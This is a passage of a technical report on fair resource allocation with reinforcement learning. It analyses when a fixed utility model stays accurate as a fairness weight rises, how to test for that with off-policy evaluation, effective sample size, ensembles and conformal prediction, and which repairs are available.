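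The lemma also implies that the exact utility-only model can correctly predict the total utility loss from a complete fair policy. In the earlier example of two agents who alternate in one job, with γ = 0.9, the model assigns a loss of 1 to each handover. The agents make handovers at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so the total discounted loss is 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 4.74, which is exactly how much utility the system loses by alternating. The model is still wrong about whether to make the next handover now or one step later.

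The same example shows how loose the loss bound is. If each handover brings a fairness reward of 1.9, alternating is worth 5.26 in utility and 9.0 in fairness, or 7.13 in the combined objective at β = 0.5, compared with 5 for leaving agent A on the job forever. If the fixed model's error kept A there permanently, the loss would be 2.13. With e_U = 4.74 and an exact fairness estimate, the bound allows a loss of 47.

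### Why the harm may peak at intermediate β

The loss bound can illustrate the earlier suggestion that utility errors do most harm at intermediate β, because the errors grow with β while their weight, 1 − β, shrinks. As an invented example, suppose that e_U = 0.1 + 2β, γ = 0.95 and the fairness estimate is exact.

| β | e_U | (1 − β)e_U | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 4 |
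| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 18 |
| 0.475 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 22 |
| 0.75 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 8 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss bound peaks just below β = 0.5, although the utility model's error is largest at β = 1. The bound doesn't always rise to a peak. If e_U = 0.1 + 0.05β, for example, it falls from β = 0 onward. If the error grows mainly at high β, the peak moves to a higher β, such as β = 0.9 when e_U is proportional to β⁹.

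A peak like this would fit both the shortfall that Kumar and Yeoh reported at intermediate β and their remark that a large β degrades the utility estimates. This connection is an inference from the formula, and without measurements of e_U, a peak in an upper bound doesn't prove a peak in the actual loss.

The inference also depends on how we measure harm. The loss in the combined objective shrinks near β = 1 partly because utility has little weight there. Suppose two allocations are equally fair, one is worth 5 in utility and the other 3, and the model ranks them in the wrong order. At β = 0.99 the allocator still picks the worse one, because the model's utility estimates break the tie. The combined objective falls by only 0.02, but the agents lose 2 units of utility. The utility model's influence disappears only at β = 1, so utility losses may persist at values of β very close to 1.

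Which fairness weights count as "intermediate" depends on the units of the fairness measure. If the operator records wages in cents instead of dollars, utility becomes 100 times as large and variance 10,000 times as large. As a result, β = 0.0099 now produces the decisions that β = 0.5 produced before.

Kumar and Yeoh's environments differ in much the same way. For a planner that weighs total undiscounted utility against final variance, always choosing agent 5 in BiasedDM, where variance is tiny, remains best until β reaches about 0.98. In JobAlloc, the first handover is worthwhile at about 0.0008, and four nearly equal turns are best from about 0.005. Discounting and limited foresight shift these thresholds, but not enough to explain the difference. Utility still has 99.5% of the weight when the trade-off ends in JobAlloc, but only 2% when it begins in BiasedDM, so the shrinking factor 1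 − β can't explain a peak in both.

Another explanation, which doesn't depend on units, follows from the thresholds at the start of this section. If the model's estimate of the utility gap between two allocations is off by δ, the threshold in η moves by δ/ΔF, where ΔF is the difference in their fairness. The error changes the decision only if the current η lies between the correct threshold and the wrong one. As with the optimiser's curse, errors should therefore do the most harm near a switch, whatever the value of β there. This is consistent with a shortfall in the range where behaviour changes fastest, but it is also an inference.

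Achiam and colleagues observed a similar sensitivity when they trained simulated robots with a fixed penalty for breaking a constraint. In one task, a penalty coefficient of 1 produced policies that earned high rewards but broke the constraint by a wide margin. With a coefficient of 5, the policies never learned to earn any reward. If those coefficients were values of η, they would correspond to β = 0.5 and β = 0.83, and a search that tried only those two values would have found no useful compromise.

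### What old data can't reveal

The bounds above take the errors as given. In the worst case, no practical amount of logs from the old system would let an operator estimate the deployed policy's utility well enough to remove those errors.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, studied a setting that looks favourable. Each state-action pair has d known features, every policy's Q-values are exact weighted sums of those features, and the data covers all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. Ordinary regression works well on one-step problems in this setting with a moderate number of samples. But they proved that any method needs at least on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples to estimate a policy's value in an H-step problem to within a constant error with 90% probability. With 10 features and 20 steps, that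 is about 10¹⁴ samples.

Their hard cases need only two actions and a number of states proportional to d × H. These cases are difficult because the estimate for each step relies on the estimate for the next, so a small error can grow geometrically as the calculation moves back to the first step. Wang and colleagues find that avoiding this requires either old data close to what the new policy would produce or features that satisfy much stronger conditions.

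*Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) found a harsher limit for problems without a fixed end. Even with well-conditioned features, in some cases no finite number of samples is enough, and with the best possible conditioning, the lower bound on the number of samples is still exponential in d. The paper also gives a positive result, but only under an assumption that limits the distribution shift.

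How much data coverage an operator needs depends on how they intend to use β. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) distinguishes data that covers a single policy from data that covers all policies. An operator who has settled on one β mainly needs data from the states its policy visits, while one who wants to adjust β in a running system needs data for every policy the adjustment could produce.

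Data that covers only the best policy may not be enough, even with other strong assumptions. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) built a problem in which the learner knows that the correct value function is one of four candidates, and everything the best policy does appears in the data at least about half as often. The first choice is between two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ. The better action leads to a state where the logged action is best. The other leads to a state where one of two actions gives a reward of 1, but neither appears in the logs.

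To choose safely, the learner must find out which first action leads where. It can do so by detecting the small difference in reward, or by tracing the route through a large set of intermediate states. Liu and colleagues proved that reaching an average loss of at most ε takes at least on the order of

(1/ε) · min(√S, 1/Δ²)

samples, where S is the number of states. If Δ is 0.01 and there are very many states, the second factor is 10,000. The general point is that a learner can know the value function quite precisely and still not know which policy is safe to use.

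Near a threshold in β, two allocations have almost the same combined value, so Δ is small by definition. If the values are correct, choosing the worse one loses little in that step. But in Liu and colleagues' problem, a slightly worse first action leads to a state where the logs lack the data needed to choose a good action, and the loss there can be much larger than Δ. These cases are deliberately hard, and none of the results shows that Job or Matthew is one of them. The results also apply only to fixed logs. In a simulator like Kumar and Yeoh's, an operator can run the deployed policy and collect the missing data.

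## When is a fixed utility model safe to rely on, and how can one tell?

Kumar and Yeoh advise operators to use the split method where possible and the fixed-utility method where the utility function is a black box. An operator with a black box must still check whether the function's estimates stay accurate once fairness has some weight. Worst-case bounds are too loose to settle this. The nature of the task gives a first indication, and tests can provide stronger evidence.

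### Conditions that favour a fixed model

A fixed utility model is safest in tasks where each decision yields its utility immediately and leaves later options unchanged. Its estimates then don't depend on a forecast of later decisions, so they can't contain continuation error. The model is also safer when its training data include the states that a fair policy reaches, because this limits coverage error.

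Errors do no harm as long as they leave the ranking of allocations intact. Suppose the model's utility total for any allocation is off by at most e, and the fairness estimate is accurate. The error can then change the gap between two combined scores by at most 2(1 − β)e, so any decision with a larger margin is safe. At β = 0.5 and e = 0.3, that means any margin above 0.3. An error that multiplies all utility gaps by the same factor is also fairly harmless, because it only changes the effective fairness weight. If the model doubles every gap, β = 0.5 produces the decisions that β = 0.33 should produce.

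A fairness weight β that changes few decisions usually keeps the system near the states the utility model was trained on. This is much less reliable when single decisions have lasting effects. In the earlier worst case, changing 2% of decisions moved 38% of the discounted visits to different states.

BiasedDM is the clearest case where a fixed utility model is safe, because giving the resource to agent i is always worth 0.2 × i, regardless of who received it before. With γ = 0.9, an exact utility-only model assigns a value of 10 to giving the resource to agent 5 and 9.2 to giving it to agent 1. Both values assume that agent 5 receives every later resource. Under a policy that serves all five agents equally, later steps are worth 0.6 on average instead of 1, so the model's totals are about 3.6 too high. But this excess is the same for every allocation, so it doesn't affect the comparison between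 them.

A smaller error remains, because a fair policy reacts to each allocation. If agent 5 gets the resource now instead of agent 1, the policy may compensate five steps later by serving agent 1 in agent 5's place. The choice then affects only the order in which they are served, and the true difference is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9⁵) = 0.33, not 0.8. If the delay is similar for every pair of agents, all the gaps are too large by about the same factor. This has the same effect as lowering β, so the operator gets a different compromise from the one intended, but not a wasteful one.

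Kumar and Yeoh's results fit this account. If the agents' shares have variance v, the highest utility possible in 100 steps is about 60 + 20√(50v). This limit is 66.6 at the variance listed for the fixed-utility method and 68.1 at the variance listed for the split method. The fixed-utility method achieved 63.38 and the split method 63.65, so the fixed-utility method came closer to its limit. The comparison is rough because warm starts may also affect the recorded shares.

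Matthew is close to the opposite case because advantages compound, a fair policy produces middle-sized agents that were rare in training, and each agent's prospects depend heavily on its rivals.

A fixed utility model can work well even when a task doesn't meet every condition. In JobAlloc, the value of a handover depends on later decisions, yet the fixed-utility method came close to the best possible result. The conditions are therefore more useful for deciding how much testing a system needs than for deciding whether a fixed model is safe.

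### Does lowering β restore optimal behaviour?

Kumar and Yeoh write that a trusted utility model comes with "the guarantee to behave optimally" as β is reduced. They base this on a proposition, stated without proof, that all models trained with the fixed-utility method maximize utility as β approaches 0. This is true of the utility that the model estimates, but actual utility is optimal only if the model already led to optimal decisions at β = 0. If a vendor's model achieves 90% of the possible utility on its own, lowering β can bring the system back only to 90%.

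Nobody showed that the fixed networks in the experiments were optimal at β = 0. How low β must be also depends on the task. In JobAlloc, a far-sighted planner would make handovers at a β of about 0.0008, so a setting of 0.01 can produce behaviour very different from the old system's.

Lowering β during operation raises a further problem, because the system starts from states that the fair policy created. If an operator runs Matthew at β = 0.5 for 100 steps and then sets β to 0, the model must rank ten agents of similar size. At β = 0, decisions depend only on the model, so any errors about such agents have their full effect. Kumar and Yeoh tested their trained models at many values of β but report no test in which β changed during an episode.

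In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) ran a similar handover test on simulated robots. They trained agents independently, then had one agent take over partway through another's successful run. In Humanoid, where a two-legged robot has to stay upright, agents trained with the PPO algorithm failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests but in 81.6% of takeovers from other PPO agents. For another algorithm, SAC, the failure rate rose from 0.9% to 38%. With Ant, a four-legged robot that rarely falls, SAC's failure rate rose only from 0.6% to 2.7%.

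Value estimates were also unreliable after a takeover. In Humanoid, SAC agents gave their own states an average Q-value of about 590. For states where they took over from other SAC agents and succeeded, the average was 305, although they earned almost as much reward as the agents they replaced.

Allocation systems can't fall over as robots can, and a policy with a modest fairness weight may be closer to the utility-only policy than two independently trained robots are to each other. In some environments, switching will also do little harm. In JobAlloc, for example, whoever has the job when β drops to 0 can keep it. Still, good performance from the usual starting states doesn't guarantee good performance after a switch. An operator can test this by running the fair policy for half an episode, setting β to 0, and comparing the fixed model's performance from there with that of a utility model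 trained from the same midpoint states. The old system's past performance is the wrong benchmark because that system began from different states.

### A test procedure

The operator should start at β = 0, where any error belongs to the original model, and then raise β in steps. Equal steps can skip the range where behaviour changes, so the operator should instead apply the new score to logged states and choose the values of β at which, say, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of decisions would differ. The operator should also decide in advance how much error would stop the increases.

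The operator runs the system and compares the utility predicted at each step with the discounted utility that agents later receive. In a system without a fixed end, this requires a long wait. If rewards are steady and γ = 0.95, it takes 60 steps to collect about 95% of the discounted total. Totals that start one step apart share most of their rewards, so the number of separate runs matters more than the number of steps.

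The comparison needs to be broken down by group and by kind of state, for example by agents' relative totals or by whether rivals compete for the same resource. Otherwise, overestimates for one group can hide underestimates for another.

A simulator that can restart from a chosen state also allows the operator to separate the two sources of error. From a state that the deployed policy reached, make the allocation in question and then continue in one set of runs with the utility-only policy and in another with the deployed policy. Write Q_old and Q_new for the average returns. The model's error is then

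U − Q_new = (U − Q_old) + (Q_old − Q_new).

The first bracket is the model's error about the future it was trained to predict, which grows when coverage is poor. The second is continuation error. Suppose the model predicts 7, the utility-only continuation returns 10 and the deployed one returns 8. The model underestimates the utility-only return by 3, but the change in continuation offsets 2 of that, so comparing the prediction with the deployed return would show an error of only 1. Running this test on Matthew could show how much of the shortfall comes from unfamiliar states, the cause Kumar and Yeoh suspect.

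The operator can then check the ranking of allocations, which can be wrong even when the predicted totals are nearly right, as in the earlier example of ten-step turns. In a simulator, the operator can try the two highest-scoring allocations from the same state, continue with the deployed policy, and compare both utility and fairness. Small gaps take many runs to detect: if returns have a standard deviation of 5, a gap of 0.5 is twice its standard error only after about 800 runs of each allocation, though using the same random events for both can reduce this number. A live system can't replay a state, but it can choose randomly between the top two allocations when their scores nearly tie.

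The operator then estimates how much the states now visited overlap with the training data, or with logs from β = 0 if the training data are unavailable. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish old records from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a record an 80% probability of being new, states like that one are now about 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as common as in the old data.

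Poor overlap is a warning but doesn't prove harm. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that statistical tests for changed inputs can raise an alarm even when a model's performance hasn't suffered. Such tests can also miss a real problem, such as the hidden rival next to the vacant job.

The last step is to train a utility model at the same β, with several random seeds, and compare the actual utility and fairness of the systems using the fixed and retrained models. The earlier tests find errors, but only this comparison measures how much performance the system loses by keeping the model fixed. If the retrained model does no better, the errors may be harmless, or both models may share a limitation such as agents' narrow view of the grid.

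### How many old records still count?

Overlap can be summarized as an *effective sample size*. Each old record gets a weight w, the frequency of that kind of record under the deployed policy divided by its frequency under the old one. The formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

Suppose there are 1,000 old records. The deployed policy rarely produces situations like 900 of them, so those get a weight of 0.2 each, and the other 100 get 8.2 each. The weights add up to 180 + 820 = 1,000, and their squares add up to 36 + 6,724 = 6,760. The effective sample size is the square of the first sum divided by the second, 1,000,000/6,760, or about 148. A weighted average of these records is roughly as precise as an ordinary average of 148 records, because a tenth of the records have 82% of the total weight.

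For weights that average 1, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives the effective fraction of the sample in an equivalent form, 1/(1 + the variance of the weights). In the example, the variance is 5.76, so the fraction is 14.8%. The paper also recommends checking the largest single weight as a share of the total, which is only 0.8% here. If one record had a weight of 500.5 and the other 999 had 0.5 each, it would hold half the total weight, and the effective sample size would be about 4.

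The effective sample size doesn't account for states that the deployed policy visits but that never appear in the old records. Those states have no old records to weight, so the effective sample size can stay at 148 even when the policy visits them. The frequency-ratio bound on the model's error is infinite for these states. An operator therefore also needs to count how many new states have no close match in the old data.

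### Evaluating a new policy from old logs

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records collected under one policy to estimate the reward another would produce. It is appealing when testing a fairness weight on real people would be risky. The simplest version divides the new policy's probability of making each recorded decision by the old policy's, multiplies these ratios across steps, and weights the recorded outcome by the product.

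Suppose the old system followed the utility-only policy but chose randomly among five allocations in 5% of steps. An allocation that only the new policy favours then has a 1% probability. A record that matches the new policy at one such step gets a weight of about 100, and one that matches at three gets about a million. If the old system never chose randomly, such records don't exist.

Medical studies show how small the effective sample size can become. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of treatment after stroke, used records of 44,894 patients but had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21%. It cites 10% as a common minimum. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) used 500 patient histories and had an effective sample size of 1.9 for its proposed policy.

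Overlap can also disappear as an operator changes a single parameter. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studied language models that generate N answers and keep the best. The effective sample size fell from 3,973 at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256. An operator should likewise recalculate the effective sample size each time they raise β.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) is the closest study to fair allocation. It covers single-round rules that score people and treat the highest-scoring ones until the budget runs out, with each person either treated or not. Li varied how closely the logging policy, which collected the data, matched the rule under evaluation. With the most sharply focused logging policies, the median effective sample was 56% of the records when the logging policy used the rule's own scores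 and 19% when it used unrelated ones. The share of cases in which simple weighting was off by more than 10% rose from 8% to 32%, although no weight could exceed 50.

Effective sample size was a good indicator of which logging situations were risky. It was much worse for comparing different rules on the same log, which is what an operator does when comparing several values of β on one log. In those comparisons, it indicated the right direction only 58% of the time.

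Li's calculations also depended on knowing how likely the old policy was to make each decision. When Li estimated these probabilities instead, the share of cases with errors above 10% rose from 6% to between 37% and 63%. With the crudest estimate, a single average treatment rate for everyone, the diagnostic reversed, so that the cases with the highest apparent effective sample size had the largest errors. Doubly robust methods, which combine weighting with a model of outcomes, were much less affected.

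Choosing a rule and evaluating it on the same data made the rule look better than it was. Splitting the data between the two tasks reduced this bias by 58% to 92%. An operator who searches the logs for the best β should therefore evaluate the chosen value on records not used in the search.

Another approach, fitted Q evaluation, trains a new Q-function on the old records but uses the new policy's choice for each next action. This addresses continuation error without multiplying weights, but it can't correct coverage error in states missing from the old data. Discarding records with extreme weights doesn't solve this either, and *DOLCE* (2025) points out that doing so typically changes the population under evaluation. That is a serious drawback for fairness, because the discarded records may concern agents whom the old system seldom served.

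### Disagreement between models

An operator with several utility models can measure how much their predictions differ. An *ensemble* is a set of models trained for the same task from different random starting points, often on different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data were plentiful and to vary where data were scarce, so high variance can indicate coverage error. Kumar and Yeoh trained five joint-method networks at β = 0 in each environment, and these could serve as an ensemble.

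The most useful test is to give the allocator each of the five networks' utility estimates in turn and count how often the chosen allocation changes. If it never changes, differences in the networks' predicted totals matter little for allocation.

Agreement among the five networks doesn't show that their estimates are right. All five learned from utility-only decisions and local observations, so they can share the same continuation error and blind spots. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses disagreement among several Q-functions, measured by their variance, as a warning signal, but notes that it doesn't by itself distinguish random noise from a real shift. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) treats disagreement as a proxy for a model's uncertainty, not as a complete test for unusual situations.

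Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three models to predict what would happen next in a simulated task where a robot pushes a block, then compared the models' disagreement with their actual errors. In ordinary conditions, disagreement ranked the difficulty of one-step predictions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56. On a slippery floor, the typical error rose to 2.79 times its ordinary level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its ordinary level. A change in lighting that did not affect the block's movement raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

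They traced the failure to the models using the block's position but not its response to pushes, which is where a change in friction would show. Adding more varied models is therefore unlikely to help. Comparing each prediction with what happened next did reveal the change, because the prediction error doubled. The parallel with a fairness weight isn't exact, since the weight changes decisions and not the physics, but nothing would make utility-only models disagree about continuation error either. Comparing predictions with outcomes should therefore come before any measure of disagreement between models.

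*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a disagreement-based monitor for cases where outcomes arrive late or never. D3M is designed to raise an alarm only when a shift worsens predictions. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift, and its detection rate varied between runs.

### Conformal prediction after a change of policy

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to put an interval around each new prediction. Given 99 cases that the model wasn't trained on, the operator uses the 90th smallest absolute error as the margin on either side. The interval will contain the next outcome at least 90% of the time, provided the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. The method works with any model, including a black box.

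A fairness weight breaks that condition. *C-GRPO* (2026) limits the resulting loss of coverage to at most the total variation distance between the old and new data. In the earlier example, where that distance is 0.38, a 90% guarantee drops to 52%, even if outcomes in each state stay the same. Actual coverage in the paper's experiments stayed well above the guaranteed minimum.

Weighting past errors can correct for some shifts. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes the standard approach, which gives more weight to errors from inputs that have become more common and assumes that the distribution of outcomes for a given input does not change. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) makes a similar assumption about prediction errors when a controller changes the states it visits. Continuation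 error violates both assumptions, because the same state and allocation lead to different long-run utility under the deployed policy.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) makes the reverse assumption. Its method allows a new policy to change the outcomes in a given context but requires each context to stay as common as before. That suits one-off decisions, but in sequential allocation a fairness weight changes both which states the system visits and what follows from them.

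*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both changes. Its method adds k steps of recorded rewards to an estimate of all later rewards, and weights the records to reflect the new policy. In two small simulations with γ = 0.8, the method's 90% intervals had close to 90% coverage after modest policy changes, while intervals taken directly from the learned model had too little coverage.

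Gan and colleagues' method requires the old policy to have had a real chance of taking every action. It also relies on a learned model for the part of the return beyond k steps. If rewards are steady, that part is γᵏ of the total, so at k = 5 it is 33% for γ = 0.8 and 77% for γ = 0.95. They train this model for the new policy. If an operator used the fixed utility model instead, most of the outcome used to test that model at γ = 0.95 would be its own estimate.

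Choosing β by comparing intervals is also a problem because, as Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformal Policy Control*, using prediction sets to select a policy invalidates the sets' coverage guarantee. The policy then depends on the data used to calibrate the sets. Their method accounts for the selection in the calibration. It starts with a policy whose risk is known to be acceptable and limits how much more likely any action may become under a new policy. It then relaxes this limit step by step and stops before the estimated risk exceeds the operator's tolerance.

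This is a good template for raising β gradually, but the guarantee doesn't transfer directly. The guarantee requires known action probabilities, while a trained allocator picks its top allocation with certainty. It also assumes that the frequency of each situation stays fixed, whereas each allocation changes the next state. And it covers average risk, so a policy could meet the limit overall while one group of agents fares badly.

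### When the model can only be queried

Most of the procedure works even when the model is a black box. The operator can record each observation, the model's scores, the chosen allocation and the rewards that followed. With these records, the operator can compare predictions with outcomes, measure the margins between allocations and find which decisions a given β would change. The operator can also vary one input at a time, such as an agent's lead over the others, and look for sudden jumps in the score.

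The operator has to get some information from the vendor or estimate it. A predicted total is hard to interpret without the discount factor. If the vendor doesn't disclose it, the operator can estimate it by finding the value that best matches predictions with returns at β = 0. Logs from β = 0 can substitute for the training data, although they won't include rare situations that the vendor covered elsewhere. An ensemble is harder to replace, because copies trained to imitate the black box will disagree where the operator made few queries, and that is weak evidence of where the vendor had few examples.

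The operator can still train a separate utility model for comparison, since this requires observed rewards, not access to the black box. If the utilities are people's stated preferences, there may be no later reward to check them against. The operator would then have to ask whether people still rank the options the same way in the situations the fair policy creates.

At every level of access, the outcomes used to test the model must not come from the model itself. Otherwise its errors never appear in the results, as in the homelessness test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy searching for high predicted returns can find and exploit cases where a model is wrong. Selection therefore makes the problem worse, because the chosen allocations are likely to include the model's largest overestimates. A second model trained on the same records may share those errors. The outcomes should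 therefore be rewards that agents actually received, or come from a simulator that calculates rewards without using the model.

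## What repairs are there, and what does each cost?

The most thorough repair is to let the utility model keep learning after the fairness weight takes effect. To do this, the operator must be able to observe the utility each agent receives and run the system at the new weight. Operators who can't do both have weaker options, such as correcting the fixed model's output, keeping the system close to the states the model was trained on, or limiting the fairness weight β.

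### Retraining with the split method

The split method learns from records of single steps. Each record contains what the agents observed, the allocation, every agent's utility and fairness rewards, and what the agents observed next. Kumar and Yeoh use each record for one update:

1. The two networks score the actions available at the next observation, and the program combines the scores as (1 − β)U + βF.
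2. The central allocator finds the best next allocation for these combined scores.
3. Training moves U towards the utility reward plus γ times the utility value of that allocation.
4. Training moves F towards the fairness reward plus γ times the fairness value of that allocation.

The last two steps use values from older copies of the networks, which training updates periodically. Choosing an allocation with one network and estimating its value with another reduces the overestimates that come from always choosing the highest score.

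Suppose β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and an agent on the job has just earned a utility reward of 1 and a fairness reward of −0.5. At the next step, staying has U = 8 and F = −6, for a combined score of 1. Leaving has U = 5 and F = −1, for a combined score of 2, so the allocator chooses leaving. U then moves towards 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and F towards −0.5 − 0.9 × 1 = −1.4. If U were trained on utility alone, the update would use the value of staying instead and move U towards 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2.

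Choosing the next allocation by the combined score removes continuation error, because U learns the value of the decisions the deployed policy will make. Coverage error shrinks because the system collects its records while running at the new β.

Coverage is imperfect even with the split method. Kumar and Yeoh's memory holds 250,000 steps, and 1,000 training episodes of Matthew produce only about 200,000, so no records drop out. States typical of the final policy may therefore make up only part of the training data. Old records still help reduce continuation error, because the next allocation is recomputed at each update.

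*Neural Approximate Dynamic Programming for On-Demand Ride-Pooling* (2019) used a similar procedure for shared rides. It scored the saved feasible actions with the value function and solved for the best matching before updating the values.

The split method needs utility rewards and many trial decisions, but not access to the old utility model. Training one of Kumar and Yeoh's models on a single processor node took between 30 minutes (in BiasedDM) and 2 hours (in Matthew). Part of the computation is solving an allocation problem for every record used in an update. Training begins with mostly random decisions, and the random share falls to 5% over the first half of the episodes. That is harmless in a simulator, but a homelessness service couldn't reasonably assign places at random for months.

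### Three models for the whole range of β

An operator can adjust β without a split model for every value. In the Matthew environment, Kumar and Yeoh selected three training values spread evenly over those they had tried, and ran each β with the model trained at the nearest of the three. The resulting Pareto front closely matched the one from models trained at every value. They found similar results in the other environments.

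The match between the two fronts is visual, with no numerical distance reported. The comparison is also only between split models, so it doesn't show how close either front is to the best possible one.

A split model used at a β other than the one it was trained at has a milder form of the fixed model's problem. If the training values were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a system running at β = 0.6 would use utility estimates learned at 0.5, while the fixed-utility method would use estimates learned at 0. The smaller difference in β should mean that fewer decisions change and more of the visited states resemble those in the training data, which may be why three models are enough.

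The joint method treats both errors too, but only at the β used in training. Its single network moves towards

(1 − β)r_u + βr_f + γ · Q(next observation, next allocation),

where r_u and r_f are the utility and fairness rewards. Covering eleven values of β would take eleven joint networks, compared with six networks for three split models.

Performance gives little reason to prefer either method. At the same β, the joint method had about 2% more utility and 6% less variance than the split method in Plant. In Job, their utility was almost equal, but the split method had about half the joint method's variance.

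### Giving the model β as an input

Training one utility model on data from several values of β would reduce coverage error. In Matthew, for example, the training data would include more middle-sized agents. But if β isn't an input to the model, this training can't remove continuation error, because the same state has different correct values at different weights.

In the earlier example of two agents sharing a job, agent A's value is 10 if it keeps the job and 2.91 if the agents alternate. A model trained equally on both cases would predict about 6.5, which is wrong for either policy. With β as an input, it could learn both values.

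Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, tested this kind of model on simulated movement tasks that combined two goals. They drew a random weight for each update, so one record could train the model for any weight. This worked well for a point moving on a plane, but the model did not learn a good policy for a four-legged "ant". They concluded that a single model for all weights may be harder to learn than the correction they proposed.

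An allocation system could draw a random β for each update and solve the allocator's problem at that β. It would need both kinds of reward, data from across the range of β, and probably a larger network. Kumar and Yeoh did not give their networks β as an input, so their results don't show whether one model that takes β could replace their three.

### Adapting old Q-values to a new policy

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) shows how to adapt a model when an operator has the old model and its training records but can't run new trials. The method ranks the goals instead of adding weighted scores. It optimizes a lower-ranked goal only over actions whose value for each higher-ranked goal is within a threshold ε of the best.

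In one test by Rietz and colleagues, an agent had to avoid an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U and, as a second priority, reach a goal beyond it. The researchers trained a model for each task separately and combined the two without further training. The agent never hit the obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck inside the U because the goal model had learned to head straight for the goal, which the priority on avoiding the obstacle now prevented.

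They then retrained the goal model on its old records, allowing only actions that respected the first priority. The values inside the U fell, and the agent learned to drive out and around. It did about as well as a benchmark path-planning algorithm, without any new trials.

This removes continuation error, but coverage error remains wherever the saved records lack states the new policy reaches. The agent in this test started from random positions, so its records probably covered the area well. Records from a system that always favoured the same agents would be less useful.

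The method adapts only the lower-ranked values, so it would adapt the utility model only if fairness ranked first. If utility ranked first, the method would leave the utility estimates unchanged and use the threshold to limit how much estimated utility each decision gives up.

With a threshold, the allocator can pick compromises that it would miss with a weighted score. Of the four allocations in the earlier example, C had a utility of 5 and a fairness of −1.5, and the allocator did not pick it at any β. If utility ranks first and ε = 5, the allocator may choose among A, B and C, whose utilities are 10, 8 and 5. It picks C because C is the fairest of the three.

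The operator has to set ε by hand, and small permitted losses can add up. In the two-agent job example, each handover loses 1 under the utility-only model. Setting ε to 1 therefore permits every handover, and alternating at every opportunity loses 4.74 in total.

### Correcting the sum without retraining its parts

Hunt and colleagues leave the separately learned Q-values unchanged and subtract a correction from their weighted sum. As with Laroche and colleagues' egocentric advisors, that sum is too high when the goals call for different actions. With weight b on the first goal, the corrected score is

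bQ₁ + (1 − b)Q₂ − C.

They proved that the right C gives the optimal values for the combined task. Their proof concerns policies that choose actions at random, favouring those with higher values. For a system that always takes the highest-scoring action, the same reasoning gives

C(s, a) = γ · E[b · max Q₁ + (1 − b) · max Q₂ − max(bQ₁ + (1 − b)Q₂ − C)],

where each maximum is over the actions in the next state. The correction is the expected gap between what the two goals could achieve separately and what one policy can achieve for both.

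The correction fixes the earlier example, in which the system waits forever between two goals. Each goal is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and b is 0.5. Going to either goal scores 0.5 and staying scores 0.9, so the uncorrected system stays. The correction for staying is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5) = 0.45. This lowers the score for staying to 0.45, which is less than 0.5, so the system goes to a goal.

Hunt and colleagues tested the correction in movement tasks with three rewarded places. One gave a reward of 1 for the first goal only, another gave 1 for the second goal only, and the third gave 0.75 for each goal. With equal weights, the third place was the best, but adding the Q-values generally did not lead the system there. The corrected system found it with a moving point, a simulated arm and the ant. A simpler version learned C only at b = 0.5 and multiplied it by 4b(1 − b) at other weights, so at b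 = 0.2 it used 64% of the midpoint correction. It did almost as well as the full correction, except with the moving point.

This approach suits a black box because learning C requires the two models' outputs and records of what happened next, but not their internal weights or new utility rewards. However, it relies on the original estimates, so it removes continuation error but not coverage error.

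Applying the correction to fair allocation would require F to describe a policy that pursues only fairness, whereas Kumar and Yeoh train F under the deployed policy. The correction would also have to apply to whole allocations, because one agent's handover affects what the others can do. Learning the correction becomes much harder with more than two goals, so treating each agent's utility as a separate goal could be impractical.

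### Staying close to the data

Another approach avoids unfamiliar states instead of improving the estimates there. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, learn a fair policy from a fixed dataset and penalise it for departing from the data. Their objective is to maximise

Σᵢ uᵢ(kᵢ) − κ · Σ d_D(s, a) · f(d(s, a)/d_D(s, a)).

Here kᵢ is the expected return for objective i, which could be one agent's utility. Each further unit of return adds less to uᵢ. If uᵢ is a logarithm, a small increase in return adds five times as much for an agent with a return of 2 as for one with a return of 10. The second sum compares how often each state and action occur together under the new policy, d, with how often they do in the data, d_D. The function f is zero when these frequencies are equal and grows as they diverge.

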